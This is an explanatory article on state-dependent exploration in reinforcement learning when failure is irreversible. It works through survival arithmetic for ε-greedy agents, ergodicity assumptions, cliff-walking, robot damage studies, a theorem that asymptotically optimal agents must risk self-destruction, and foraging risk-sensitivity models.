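# State-dependent exploration in reinforcement learning when failure can be fatal

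## What exploration is and what makes a failure catastrophic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. After each action, it receives a numerical score rather than the right answer, and adjusts its behavior. To learn, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. In most of the field, a bad action loses the agent a little reward and it carries on, but in some environments one bad action stops it permanently. In these environments, state-dependent exploration means varying the amount or kind of exploration with the agent's condition, especially how well it has met its needs and how close it is to a failure it cannot undo.

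Suppose a robot gathers fallen fruit in a large orchard. The orchard is a grid of squares, each move to a neighbouring square uses one unit of charge, and a full battery holds 60 units. The only charger is in a shed at the southern edge. If the charge reaches zero anywhere else, the robot stops and nobody fetches it.

### States, actions and values

The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose what to do. For now, the robot's state is the square it stands on. An *action* is a move the agent can make, here north, south, east or west. The *reward* is the number it receives after each action, say 1 for a fruit and 0 for an empty square. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state, and learning means improving that rule. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an ending. Usually, the designer then resets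 everything and the next episode begins.

The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it keeps to its policy. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

value = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An empty square next to a tree full of fruit has no reward but a high value. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the value of state s when the agent first takes action a. Discounting gives distant failures little weight. With γ = 0.9 and a steady reward at every step, rewards from the thirtieth step onward make up about 4 per cent of the discounted total, so a battery that will run out in thirty steps hardly lowers the value of a tempting move now.

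The agent does not know the true Q-values. It has only estimates, and their accuracy depends on the trials it has made. *Exploitation* means taking the action with the highest current estimate. *Exploration* means taking a different action to learn from the result. If the robot always returns to a decent tree it found to the east, it will never find out whether the unvisited northern rows hold more.

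### Two rules for choosing

The simplest way to mix the two is ε-greedy choice. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the best-looking one. With k actions available, and one of them looking best, this gives

P(best-looking action) = 1 − ε + ε/k, and P(any other action) = ε/k.

The random draw sometimes picks the best-looking action anyway, so a robot with four moves and ε = 0.1 takes a different action on 7.5 per cent of steps rather than 10 per cent.

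One drawback, which the textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* points out, is that every action except the top one gets the same chance. The robot tries a move that looks nearly as good as the best no more often than one that looks dreadful. Softmax choice grades them:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), where the sum runs over all actions b.

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At τ = 1, the robot chooses an action whose Q-value is 2 lower than another's about 14 per cent as often. If three of its four moves have Q-values 2 lower than the best move's, it takes the best one 71 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and 95 per cent at τ = 0.5.

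Neither formula accounts for how often the agent has tried an action, so both treat an estimate based on one trial the same as an estimate based on a thousand. At any positive ε or τ, every action also has some chance of being selected, including one that would destroy the agent. Softmax can make that chance very small, but only if the estimate for the fatal action is already low, which requires the agent to know something about the danger beforehand.

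The chapter also gives the usual advice to start ε high and lower it as the agent gains experience. That makes exploration depend on the agent's age, so a young robot with four units of charge left would explore as often as one that had just left the charger.

### External and internal state

So far the robot's state is its position. Suppose it stands ten squares north of the charger. With 25 units of charge, a random step north is harmless because it uses one unit and adds only one more to the trip back. With 11 units, the same step leaves the robot eleven squares from the charger with enough charge to move ten. A policy that depends only on position has to be the same for both situations, however much the robot learns.

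Position is part of the *external state*, which covers where the agent is and what surrounds it. Charge is part of the *internal state*, which covers the agent's own condition, including damage, temperature and remaining budget. Formally, both belong in the state because the standard theory (the Markov decision process) requires a state to contain whatever affects what happens next, and charge clearly does. Suppose the robot with 11 units already knows that south is its best move and follows ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. Each of the other three moves would leave it too far from the charger to get back on its remaining charge, so it has a 7.5 per cent chance of stranding itself on that single step. With 25 units, on the same square and with the same ε, the chance is zero.

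Some recent agents observe both their surroundings and their internal state. Grimbly et al. (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, built a simulated forager with two external observations, its position and a resource, and three internal ones, for hunger, thirst and suffocation. A trial lasts at most 60 steps and ends early if the agent dies. One version spread its attention evenly over four channels. Another had the same total attention but gave more to whichever channel it currently estimated was most needed. Over the learning phase, in 11 layouts with 32 random seeds each, the 95 per cent interval for survival was 16 to 24 per cent for the even version and 37 to 46 per cent for the other. This suggests that sensing the most pressing need well improves survival considerably, but the comparison does not measure what an agent loses by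 having no internal observations, because both versions had them.

A body that can deteriorate adds a further complication. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which also feeds a network both external and internal observations, defines vulnerability as a loop in which the agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so regulation gets harder as the agent deteriorates. A robot whose motors weaken at low charge would need more than ten units to travel ten squares just when it had few left. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that internal signals such as energy should inform the decision whether to explore or exploit, but as an architectural suggestion it leaves open whether low energy should increase or decrease exploration.

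### Failure as a state with no way out

Formally, the robot with a flat battery has entered an *absorbing state*, a state that no action can leave. A catastrophic failure is an absorbing state that the agent should have avoided. Being absorbing is not enough to make a state a failure, because many tasks also end permanently when the agent succeeds.

Failure usually becomes unavoidable before the agent reaches the absorbing state. The robot with ten units of charge, eleven squares from the shed, can still move, see and pick fruit for ten more steps, but it can no longer get back to the shed. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, say that an agent has lost its *integrity* once it will inevitably reach a terminal state under any policy. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, make the same distinction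 for robot tasks, counting a state as irrecoverable if no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the task's starting conditions. Examples include an object on the floor beyond the arm's reach and a box that the robot has taped shut before putting anything in it. To label states, they save the simulator's exact state and search for a way back. They describe the resulting labels as conservative, although a search that finds no route does not quite prove that none exists.

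Whether an agent can escape a state also depends on who else can help. Christov-Moore and colleagues call terminality agent-relative, meaning that outsiders may restore the parts when the agent can't. If the orchard had a mechanic on call, a flat battery would only be an expense. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalizes this by letting the agent or the environment call for human help at a price. The catastrophe is then running out of budget, because the process enters an absorbing state and training stops.

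Destruction is harder to define in general than these cases suggest. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) offer two possible definitions: all future rewards are zero, or the agent's actions no longer affect its observations and rewards. They commit to neither, partly because an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to continue elsewhere. For a robot, an animal or a gambler with a finite stake, the simple notion of destruction is good enough.

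### The assumption that every mistake can be undone

Much of the theory of exploration excludes such states by assuming an ergodic environment. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an environment as ergodic if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with probability 1. Informally, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Their counterexample is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover by itself after a crash. They write that ergodicity rarely holds in interesting practical problems, though authors tend to present it as a harmless technicality, and that the guarantees of efficient exploration fail when it does not hold.

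Theorists like to assume ergodicity because it makes exploration simpler. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* notes that in an ergodic environment, a policy that gives every action some probability will visit every state in the long run. The agent can therefore learn everything, and an algorithm can just favour the states it has visited least. But if the environment has a fatal absorbing state that the agent can reach, a policy that keeps trying every action will eventually end up there. Cohen and colleagues say bluntly that there is no real danger under ergodicity, and that the field has therefore assumed the problem away.

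"Ergodic" also has a second meaning, which concerns rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic when the average over many agents at one moment equals the average of one agent over a long time. Its example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over single trips, the direct route earns more, about 89 points to 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely end up destroyed and earn nothing more.

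A process can be ergodic in either sense without being ergodic in the other. Baumann and colleagues also discuss a bet on a fair coin that adds 50 per cent to the player's wealth or removes 40 per cent. The average over players grows by 5 per cent a round while the typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent, although no single toss is fatal. Conversely, the direct route counts as ergodic under the looser of their two definitions, which compares the averages only in the limit, because every robot is eventually scrap and both averages are zero. A reward process can be ergodic in that sense and still be a bad place to explore, because an explorer needs the first property, a way back from wherever it ends up.

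### Dying in a simulator and dying once

In a simulator, the fruit robot can run out of battery ten thousand times. After each failure, the program restores the battery and the position, and the agent keeps what it has learned. Christov-Moore and colleagues observe that standard episodic training treats a terminal state, which can mark success or failure, as one more transition followed by a reset. They call an agent *mortal* if it faces states that are not followed by a reset. A simulated agent can also be mortal if its designer rules out resets.

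An agent can have only one life without being mortal in this sense. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that must complete a task in a single long trial, without resets or human help, using earlier data from a related environment. The motivating example is a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. But the paper assumes that there are no sink states other than success, so the agent can recover from any mistake by itself. Under this assumption, the robot could lose hours behind debris but could not suffer an irrecoverable fall down a lift shaft.

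Shaik and Venkataraman measured what happens without that assumption. Their benchmark has a parameter, ρ, that ranges from 0 to 1. Raising it makes mistakes harder to reverse but leaves a good path to the goal open. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned to reposition objects on a table, and higher ρ put the targets nearer the edge. Among agents trained without resets, the share of evaluation runs that ended beyond recovery rose from 0.10 to 0.95. For agents with resets, it stayed at zero. Some of that difference is built in, because resets undo losses. A second comparison, which added a shelf just below the table edge and within the arm's reach, is more informative. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended beyond recovery. The failures without the shelf were therefore catastrophic because the arm couldn't retrieve the objects, not because it knocked more of them off.

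In another of their results, an agent that planned with a learned model of its surroundings had to cross a region that pulled inward more strongly than the agent's motors could push. With its final policy, the agent crossed at speed and never got caught. It did get caught while exploring, and more often as the region grew. An agent that can die has to survive exploration to learn the final policy.

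### The other "state-dependent exploration"

In work on robot control the phrase already has an owner. Many algorithms there choose continuous actions, such as forces, and explore by adding fresh random noise to the chosen action at every time step. On a real machine this produces shaking. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on a robot neck that tendons pull into position and had to stop early, because the noise was damaging the tendons. Their remedy develops an older method named state-dependent exploration, which computes the noise from the state:

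action = μ(s) + Θs

Here μ(s) is the action the policy recommends and Θ is a table of random numbers. In the original method the agent draws Θ once per episode, so the same state gets the same disturbance throughout the episode and the movement stays smooth. Raffin and colleagues redraw Θ every few steps and replace s with features the policy network has learned. On a simulated one-legged hopper, redrawing every 8 steps cut their measure of jerkiness from 3.6 to 2.4, on a scale of 0 to 100, with an average score at least as good (2646 against 2434).

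This method shapes noise and can reduce wear on a machine, but it has no term for how close the machine is to failure. In the original formula, the size of the noise changes with the state only because larger inputs produce larger products, which Raffin and colleagues list among its limitations. The fruit robot would therefore explore more on a full battery if the input were its remaining charge, and more on an empty one if the input were the charge already used. Raffin and colleagues also warn against confusing their method with algorithms that draw new noise at every step but let its spread depend on the state. Those algorithms come closer to varying the amount of exploration with the agent's condition, but a state-dependent spread is a safeguard only if something ties it to the risk of ruin.

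## Checking whether a fixed exploration rate is survivable

Whether an agent can afford a fixed exploration rate is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose it follows ε-greedy choice in a state where some actions are fatal, either because they destroy it at once or because they leave it no way back. Let q be the probability that an action drawn at random is fatal. On any one step, the agent draws at random with probability ε and the draw is fatal with probability q, so the hazard, the chance of catastrophic failure on that step, is εq. If the best-looking action is safe and neither ε nor q changes, then

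P(alive after T steps) = (1 − εq)^T.

With ε = 0.1 and one fatal action in four, the hazard is 0.025 per step. The agent's chance of survival falls below 50 per cent by step 28 and to about 8 per cent by step 100.

Reducing ε to 0.01 raises survival over 100 steps to 78 per cent, but over 1,000 steps it is back to 8 per cent. Each tenfold cut in ε lets the agent survive about ten times as many steps, but it doesn't let the agent explore more, because the number of random actions it takes, up to and including the fatal one, averages 1/q, which is four here for any ε. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps, the agent would need an ε of about 0.0004, and it would then most likely take no random actions in those 100 steps.

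The fruit robot's trip home is worse. With ε = 0.1, 11 units of charge and ten squares to go, it has a 7.5 per cent chance of stranding itself at each step, so it gets home with probability 0.925^10, or 46 per cent. With 12 units it could make one wrong move and still get home, so its chance would be at least 77 per cent.

When ε and q change from step to step, the survival probability is the product of the factors (1 − ε_t q_t), and a step with no fatal actions contributes a factor of 1 however much the agent explores. Suppose an agent with ε = 0.1 spends 50 of its 1,000 steps in states where q is 0.25, and the rest where q is zero. It survives 28 per cent of the time. If it stopped exploring only on those 50 steps, it would take 5 per cent fewer random actions and survive for certain. This is the basic argument for varying the rate by state, although it assumes that the agent can tell which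 states are dangerous.

### Lowering the rate over time

A schedule that lowers ε with experience, as the usual advice recommends, does better than a constant rate, but how much better depends on how fast ε falls. Take ε = 1/t, where t counts the steps, and suppose that a fatal action stays available throughout. Survival to step T is then

(1 − q/1)(1 − q/2)(1 − q/3) … (1 − q/T),

which for large T shrinks in proportion to T^(−q). With q = 0.25, about 26 per cent of agents reach step 100, 15 per cent reach step 1,000 and 8 per cent reach step 10,000. Each further halving takes sixteen times as many steps. The decline is slow, but it has no floor, so an agent that runs for ever on this schedule dies with probability 1.

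Under ε = 1/t², about 64 per cent of agents (2/π) survive forever. This schedule differs from ε = 1/t in the sum of its exploration rates. The sum of 1/t² converges to about 1.64, while the sum of 1/t grows without limit. Whenever the sum grows without limit and q stays fixed above zero, the probability of survival tends to zero.

But that sum is also the average number of random actions the agent would ever take, even if it could never die. An average of 1.64 random draws is too few to cover four actions. The first draw is certain, since ε starts at 1, but there is an even chance that the agent never makes a second. It can easily settle permanently on a mediocre action without having tried the best one. Any schedule with a finite sum has the same defect, because the agent eventually stops making random draws, however poor its estimates are then.

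*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives two standard conditions under which an agent that lowers its exploration rate still learns the optimal policy. The agent must take every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it must always take the action it estimates to be best. Together these conditions are called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. Setting the exploration rate ε in state s to c/n(s) meets both, where n(s) is the number of visits to s so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

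They also assume an ergodic environment, which rules out fatal actions. If we drop this assumption and keep the schedule, with c = 0.5 and q = 0.25, about 29 per cent of agents survive 10,000 visits to the dangerous state, and the share tends to zero as the visits continue. Another drawback of counting visits separately for each state is that the agent acts most randomly in states it has only just reached, whose dangers it knows least about.

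Singh and colleagues point out that an agent that never stops exploring, as with a constant ε, can keep adapting if its environment changes, but never settles on optimal behavior. A designer who lowers ε on a schedule to protect the agent therefore gives up some of that ability to adapt, even where the schedule works.

### Walking beside a cliff

An agent can keep out of places where exploring is dangerous instead of exploring less. The textbook cliff-walking exercise compares two learning algorithms, one of which avoids the dangerous places. The agent must cross a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff along the edge between them. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. Both algorithms choose actions ε-greedily with ε = 0.1.

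After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, each algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

Q-learning target: r + γ max Q(s′, b), taking the maximum over all actions b

SARSA target: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

SARSA is named for the quantities in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. Its target differs from Q-learning's only when the next action is random, but this difference matters beside a cliff. Q-learning values each square as if the agent will choose perfectly from then on, so it learns that the shortest path, right along the edge, is the best one. That would be correct if the agent had stopped exploring. Because it is still exploring, it walks along the edge and occasionally takes a random step off it.

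SARSA's estimates include those falls. A random step towards the cliff happens on 2.5 per cent of the moves along the edge and loses 100 points, so each of these moves carries an average loss of about 2.5 points that Q-learning's estimates leave out. If the path passes ten cliff squares, the loss is about 25 points per crossing, and the agent falls on more than one crossing in five. Walking one row further from the edge adds only two moves. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and scores better during training, even though Q-learning more accurately estimates what a perfect agent could score.

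Singh and colleagues give a smaller example with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent never explores, the bolder choice has a value of 75.8 and the cautious one 74.9. If it explores half the time, the cautious choice is slightly better, with a value of 58.8 compared with 58.6. The best choice therefore depends on how much the agent will explore.

SARSA keeps ε at 0.1 and reduces q by taking a path farther from the edge, which does protect it. But it learned to avoid the edge by falling off it, which was possible only because each fall put it back at the start. An agent with one life would learn nothing from its first fall. SARSA also loses this protection if the designer gradually lowers ε, because the expected loss from a random step shrinks and the path moves back to the edge.

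### Falls and worn gears in a walking robot

So far only random actions have been dangerous, but for a robot still learning to walk, the action that looks best is often a mistake too. In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) compared nine ways of choosing actions, running each 50 times on a simulator of Leo, a two-legged robot. They counted falls and estimated the wear on Leo's aluminium gears, which comes from motor forces that keep changing direction. A fatigue score of 1 means a broken gear, so a score of 79 means roughly 79 gear replacements over the course of learning.

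| Method | Gear fatigue | Falls | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: always the best-looking action | 68.7 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy, with ε = 0.05 | 79.1 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Drifting noise on 5 per cent of steps | 63.2 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| Drifting noise on every step | 58.3 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| Small changes only, with ε = 0.05 | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| Slightly larger changes, with ε = 0.05 | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
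| Small changes plus drifting noise | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

Drifting noise changes gradually from one step to the next, whereas ε-greedy noise changes abruptly. The "small changes" methods restrict each motor voltage to its previous value or one of the nearest settings.

The greedy robot never explored on purpose and still fell almost 2,000 times. This calls for another term in the survival formula. If g is the probability that the best-looking action is itself fatal, then

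hazard = (1 − ε)g + εq.

Setting ε to zero still leaves g, which is highest at the start, when the agent knows least. Exploration can lower g later by improving the agent's estimates, so in principle a robot that explores could fall less often overall than a greedy one. In this experiment, no exploring robot did. The one with drifting noise on 5 per cent of steps came closest, and its difference from the greedy robot is within the margin of error.

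The kind of exploration mattered as much as the rate. At the same ε of 0.05, drifting noise led to 40 per cent fewer falls than ε-greedy noise, with no statistically significant difference in wear or reward. Koryakovskiy and colleagues conclude that ε-greedy is a poor choice for a real robot. They also tried softmax action selection but dropped it because it did no better than the greedy method at any temperature.

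No method was best at preventing both gear wear and falls. Restricting the robot to small voltage changes almost eliminated gear wear, but the robot fell more often than it did with ε-greedy exploration. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that catching a fall requires abruptly reversing the motors, which the restriction prevents. Allowing slightly larger changes led to fewer falls and more gear wear, which supports this explanation. A designer therefore has to decide which failure is irreversible before choosing the safest exploration method. The researchers recommend the small-change methods for Leo, whose gears break easily, but would give different advice for a robot with steel gears or one that a fall would wreck.

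These figures come from a simulator because the comparison would have repeatedly damaged the real Leo. For most of the methods, the researchers picked the settings that earned the most reward, so other settings might have produced fewer falls.

### Agents that must try everything

A better exploration method might seem to offer a way out. Cohen and colleagues prove that it can't, if the designer wants one particular guarantee. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its value approaches the best value attainable from wherever it now stands, in every environment that a computer could simulate:

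V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1, as the history h grows.

Here h is the record of everything the agent has done and observed, V is the value of the agent's own policy, and V* is the value of the best policy from that point on. The weak version requires only that the average over time of the gap between V* and V go to zero. Neither version penalizes past mistakes, so an agent at the bottom of a pit, where every policy earns nothing, counts as optimal.

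ε-greedy choice doesn't meet the guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold in every computable environment. Suppose some feature of the environment can be observed only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent with ε = 1/t would, on average, explore at only one of these steps ever. The agents that do meet the guarantee keep beliefs about which environment they are in. One of them, based on Thompson sampling, repeatedly draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were in that environment. Two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to gain enough information from it.

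The theorem assumes that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever, a condition Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. The proof starts with an agent that has repeated chances to carry out a plan but does so only a finite number of times. It then compares the real environment with a second one that is identical except that one more attempt would bring maximal reward for ever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same history and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it repeatedly passes up maximal reward, so the gap between its value and the best value never closes. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must carry out every such plan infinitely often.

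If one of these plans has at least a probability δ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − δ)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. This is the survival formula again, but here the guarantee requires the exploration, so no choice of ε can reduce it. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

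The formal result is that, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second situation *incapacitated*. A chess program that couldn't destroy itself would be safe, but a robot that can drive around an orchard can always drive too far from its charger, so it could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing most of its freedom to move. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because opportunities for destruction may continue but must become too rare to make up a fixed share of the agent's time.

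Researchers already knew that agents built to keep total losses low in ergodic environments fall into traps when there are any. Those agents aim to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning. An asymptotically optimal agent only has to eventually do as well as it can from its current position, so it is more surprising that this standard is fatal too.

The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction comes, so a robot with a five-year working life might well reach the end of it before being destroyed. It also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment beforehand. A robot that starts out certain that a flat battery never leads to paradise has no reason to keep testing the idea, but it loses the guarantee in environments where that belief is false.

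Above all, it doesn't apply to agents with weaker goals. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under its beliefs about all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues show why with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of ½ to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again, even though it may be missing a reward of 1 at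 every later step.

If a further attempt could also be fatal, stopping would look even better. But such an agent's caution depends on its initial beliefs, and it will take a lethal action if those beliefs make the action look promising. Cohen and colleagues propose a different, weaker goal. Their agent leaves exploration to a mentor and aims to do at least as well as the mentor.

### Training where nothing is fatal

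A simpler reply is that random exploration is acceptable in a safe training environment. If the agent's policy would be safe without exploration, and no random action can do lasting harm in that environment, then ε-greedy exploration adds no danger. Building such an environment is ordinary engineering. When q is zero, the survival probability (1 − εq)^T is 1 for every ε and T.

For this to work, q has to be zero, or extremely small, in every state the agent can reach by acting at random. An environment that is safe on average may not be safe enough. If one random action in a million is fatal and ε = 0.1, an agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a million steps but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving ten million, which is not an unusual amount of training. Gradual damage is also easy to overlook. A padded room would have made Leo's falls harmless, but under ε-greedy choice a gear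 would still have broken after about four and a half minutes.

The argument also relies on the exploration being random. An engineer can work out how often an ε-greedy agent will act foolishly, because the random draws don't depend on what it has learned. An agent that has learned to seek out information is harder to predict. It tends to head for whatever it knows least about, which may include a part of the environment the engineer forgot to make safe.

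Eventually, the agent leaves the training environment. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. The child should grow up able to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. Whether an agent learns this too depends on how its designers made the training safe. If they run the fruit robot on a mains cable, it can't strand itself, but it also can't learn what low charge means before it works in the orchard. If they train it in a simulator with resets, it can learn from its failures how much charge it needs to get home. That lesson carries over only if the simulated battery drains at least as fast as the real one.

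## Deciding whether unmet needs should raise or lower exploration

The usual argument is that an agent should explore less as its needs grow, because a failed trial that would use up only part of a well-supplied agent's surplus could kill a hungry one. For example, a robot that knows how much charge it needs to get home can explore only when it has more than that. The opposite argument is that an agent whose known options won't keep it alive has little to lose by trying an unfamiliar one, so it should explore more as its needs grow.

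Barclay, Mishra and Sparks (2018), in *State-dependent risk-taking*, similarly distinguish need-based risk-taking, where no low-risk option will get actors to the state they are aiming for, from ability-based risk-taking, where some trait or ability raises the expected value of taking risks. Full reserves aren't exactly an ability, but they also raise that expected value if they make failure less harmful.

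The two arguments for exploring are compatible because one depends on how much the agent has and the other on what it can expect to get.

### Two patches of food

Suppose an agent uses 1 unit of reserves per step and dies when its reserves reach 0. A familiar patch returns 1 unit per visit, which replaces what the agent uses. A second patch, which the agent has never visited, returns 3 units at every visit with probability 0.2 and is otherwise permanently empty, so one visit is enough to find out which.

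With 1 unit left, the agent should stay at the known patch, which would keep it alive indefinitely, because trying the new patch would kill it with probability 0.8. With 2 units, it can try the new patch once without risking death, because if it finds nothing, it can return to the known patch with 1 unit left. The trial has a probability of 0.2 of tripling its income.

Now suppose the known patch is exhausted. An agent with 1 unit left will die if it stays and has a 20 per cent chance of surviving if it leaves, so it should leave, and so should an agent with 20 units. Extra reserves still help, because they allow more trials. If there are many new patches, each with a 20 per cent chance of being rich, an agent with x units finds a rich one in time with probability 1 − 0.8^x, which is 20 per cent for 1 unit, 67 per cent for 5 and 89 per cent for 10. The agent should leave as soon as it knows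 the patch is exhausted, because each step it waits leaves it one fewer trial.

Reserves and prospects are therefore separate variables, and the agent can't decide what to do from a single measure of "need" that combines them. Even with prospects fixed, the best amount of exploration needn't rise or fall steadily with need. Suppose the known patch is productive again, one step remains before nightfall, and the agent must have 3 units by then to survive the night.

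| Reserves | Survival if it stays | Survival if it tries the new patch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | Try |
| 3 | 100% | 20% | Stay |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | Try |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | Try |

With 4 units the agent survives either way, but exploring also shows whether it has a rich patch for tomorrow. As its reserves fall, it should explore, then stop, then start again. People may do something similar. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* surveyed 472 adults in France and the UK and found that willingness to take hypothetical gambles fell and then rose as people felt poorer, although objective measures of their resources showed no such pattern.

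The agent tries the new patch for different reasons at the two ends of the table. With 4 units it goes for information, but with 1 or 2 it goes for food and would go even if it could learn nothing. Strictly speaking, trying the patch with 1 or 2 units isn't exploration, because it is already the action with the best chance of survival. An agent whose Q-values correctly measured survival would choose it even with an exploration rate of zero.

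### The energy-budget rule

The standard theory of such desperate choices concerns a small bird in winter, which feeds until dusk and then has to live off its reserves until morning. The ecologist Stephens published the model in 1981, and Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, review its derivation. The bird needs reserves of R at dusk. Its actual reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which depend on where it feeds. Then

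z = (R − μ)/σ, and P(survives the night) = 1 − Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bird does best by making z as small as possible. If it expects more than it needs, R − μ is negative, and a smaller σ pushes z further below zero. If it expects less than it needs, R − μ is positive, and a larger σ brings z down towards zero. The *energy-budget rule* follows: among options with the same mean, take the steadier one when the mean is enough and the more variable one when it isn't.

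Suppose two feeding sites would each leave the bird with 9 units on average.

| Units needed at dusk | Survival with standard deviation 1 | Survival with standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 37% |
| 8 | 84% | 63% |

The food is the same in both rows. A change of two units in the requirement is enough to reverse the choice.

The choice matters more the closer the bird is to the threshold. Suppose it needs 10 units and can choose between a steady site and one with a standard deviation of 3. If both have a mean of 11, the variable site lowers its chance of survival by 37 percentage points. At a mean of 13 the loss is 16 points, and at 19 it is about a tenth of a point. Lim and colleagues conclude that natural selection should enforce the rule only near the threshold, and that far from it a bird might prefer either site or neither. This explains some of the evidence against the rule,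 but it also means fewer experiments could refute it.

A different threshold can reverse the prediction. Lim and colleagues discuss a model in which the bird needs 1 unit to survive and 3 to breed. If it gives the two goals equal weight and expects 2.9 units, a steady site scores 0.5, because the bird will survive but not breed. A site with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 scores about 0.72. The bird should therefore choose the variable site, even though it expects almost three times what it needs to survive. However, a bird that could starve during the day may have to avoid variation even when it expects to fall short at dusk. This applies most when its reserves are very low and it still has plenty of time to feed.

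The original rule also assumes that the bird chooses once, in the morning, and can't switch. *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, a review of the theory by McNamara and Houston (1992), describes what happens if it can. At every moment, the bird should take the steadier option if its present reserves plus the average gain it can expect in the time left are enough to meet its needs at dusk, and the more variable option otherwise. Most of the benefit of gambling comes from being able to stop once the gamble has paid off. A bird that expects to end exactly at the threshold has a 50 per cent chance of survival if it can't switch. If it can, its chance is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the steadier and more variable options. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, this is 75 per cent.

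The more variable option may also have a lower mean, as an untried option often does. The bird should then still gamble on it, but only when it is further behind. Suppose the steady option gains an average of 1 unit per hour with a standard deviation of 1, the variable one gains 0.8 with a standard deviation of 3, and five hours are left. By McNamara and Houston's formula, the bird should start gambling once it is more than 5.5 units short of its requirement, compared with 5 units if both means were 1.

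### Taking variable returns and gathering information

The bird in the energy-budget rule already knows the mean and standard deviation of both options, so it chooses the variable one for the immediate reward it might get. Exploration can also improve later choices, because the agent learns from the results.

A change to the two-patch example separates these motives. Suppose each visit to the new patch independently has a 0.2 chance of yielding 3 units, and the agent knows this. The new patch then returns 0.6 units on average, compared with 1 from the known patch. An agent with 2 units and no deadline now has no reason to visit the new patch.

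In the original version, the first visit also returns 0.6 units on average, 0.4 fewer than staying. But there is a 0.2 chance that the agent will then gain 2 extra units on every later step, an average gain of 0.4 per step. One later step makes up for the initial loss on average, and each step after that adds another 0.4 on average. If the first visit comes on the agent's last step, the agent can't use what it learns.

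Gathering information therefore needs enough reserves to survive the trial and enough time to use the result. Dall and Johnstone (2002), in *Managing uncertainty*, modelled foragers that choose between a constant food source and a varying one. In the model, foragers should sample the varying source less often as their reserves fall and as the end of the foraging period approaches. They describe information as a luxury and insurance, in the form of energy reserves, as a necessity. *Interruptions to foraging and learning in a changing environment* (1999) also models a choice between two options, one with a known, constant reward and another whose average reward changes over time, so the forager has to keep sampling. Predators, competitors or bad weather can interrupt it at any time, and if the average changes during an interruption, what the forager had learned may be out of date when it returns.

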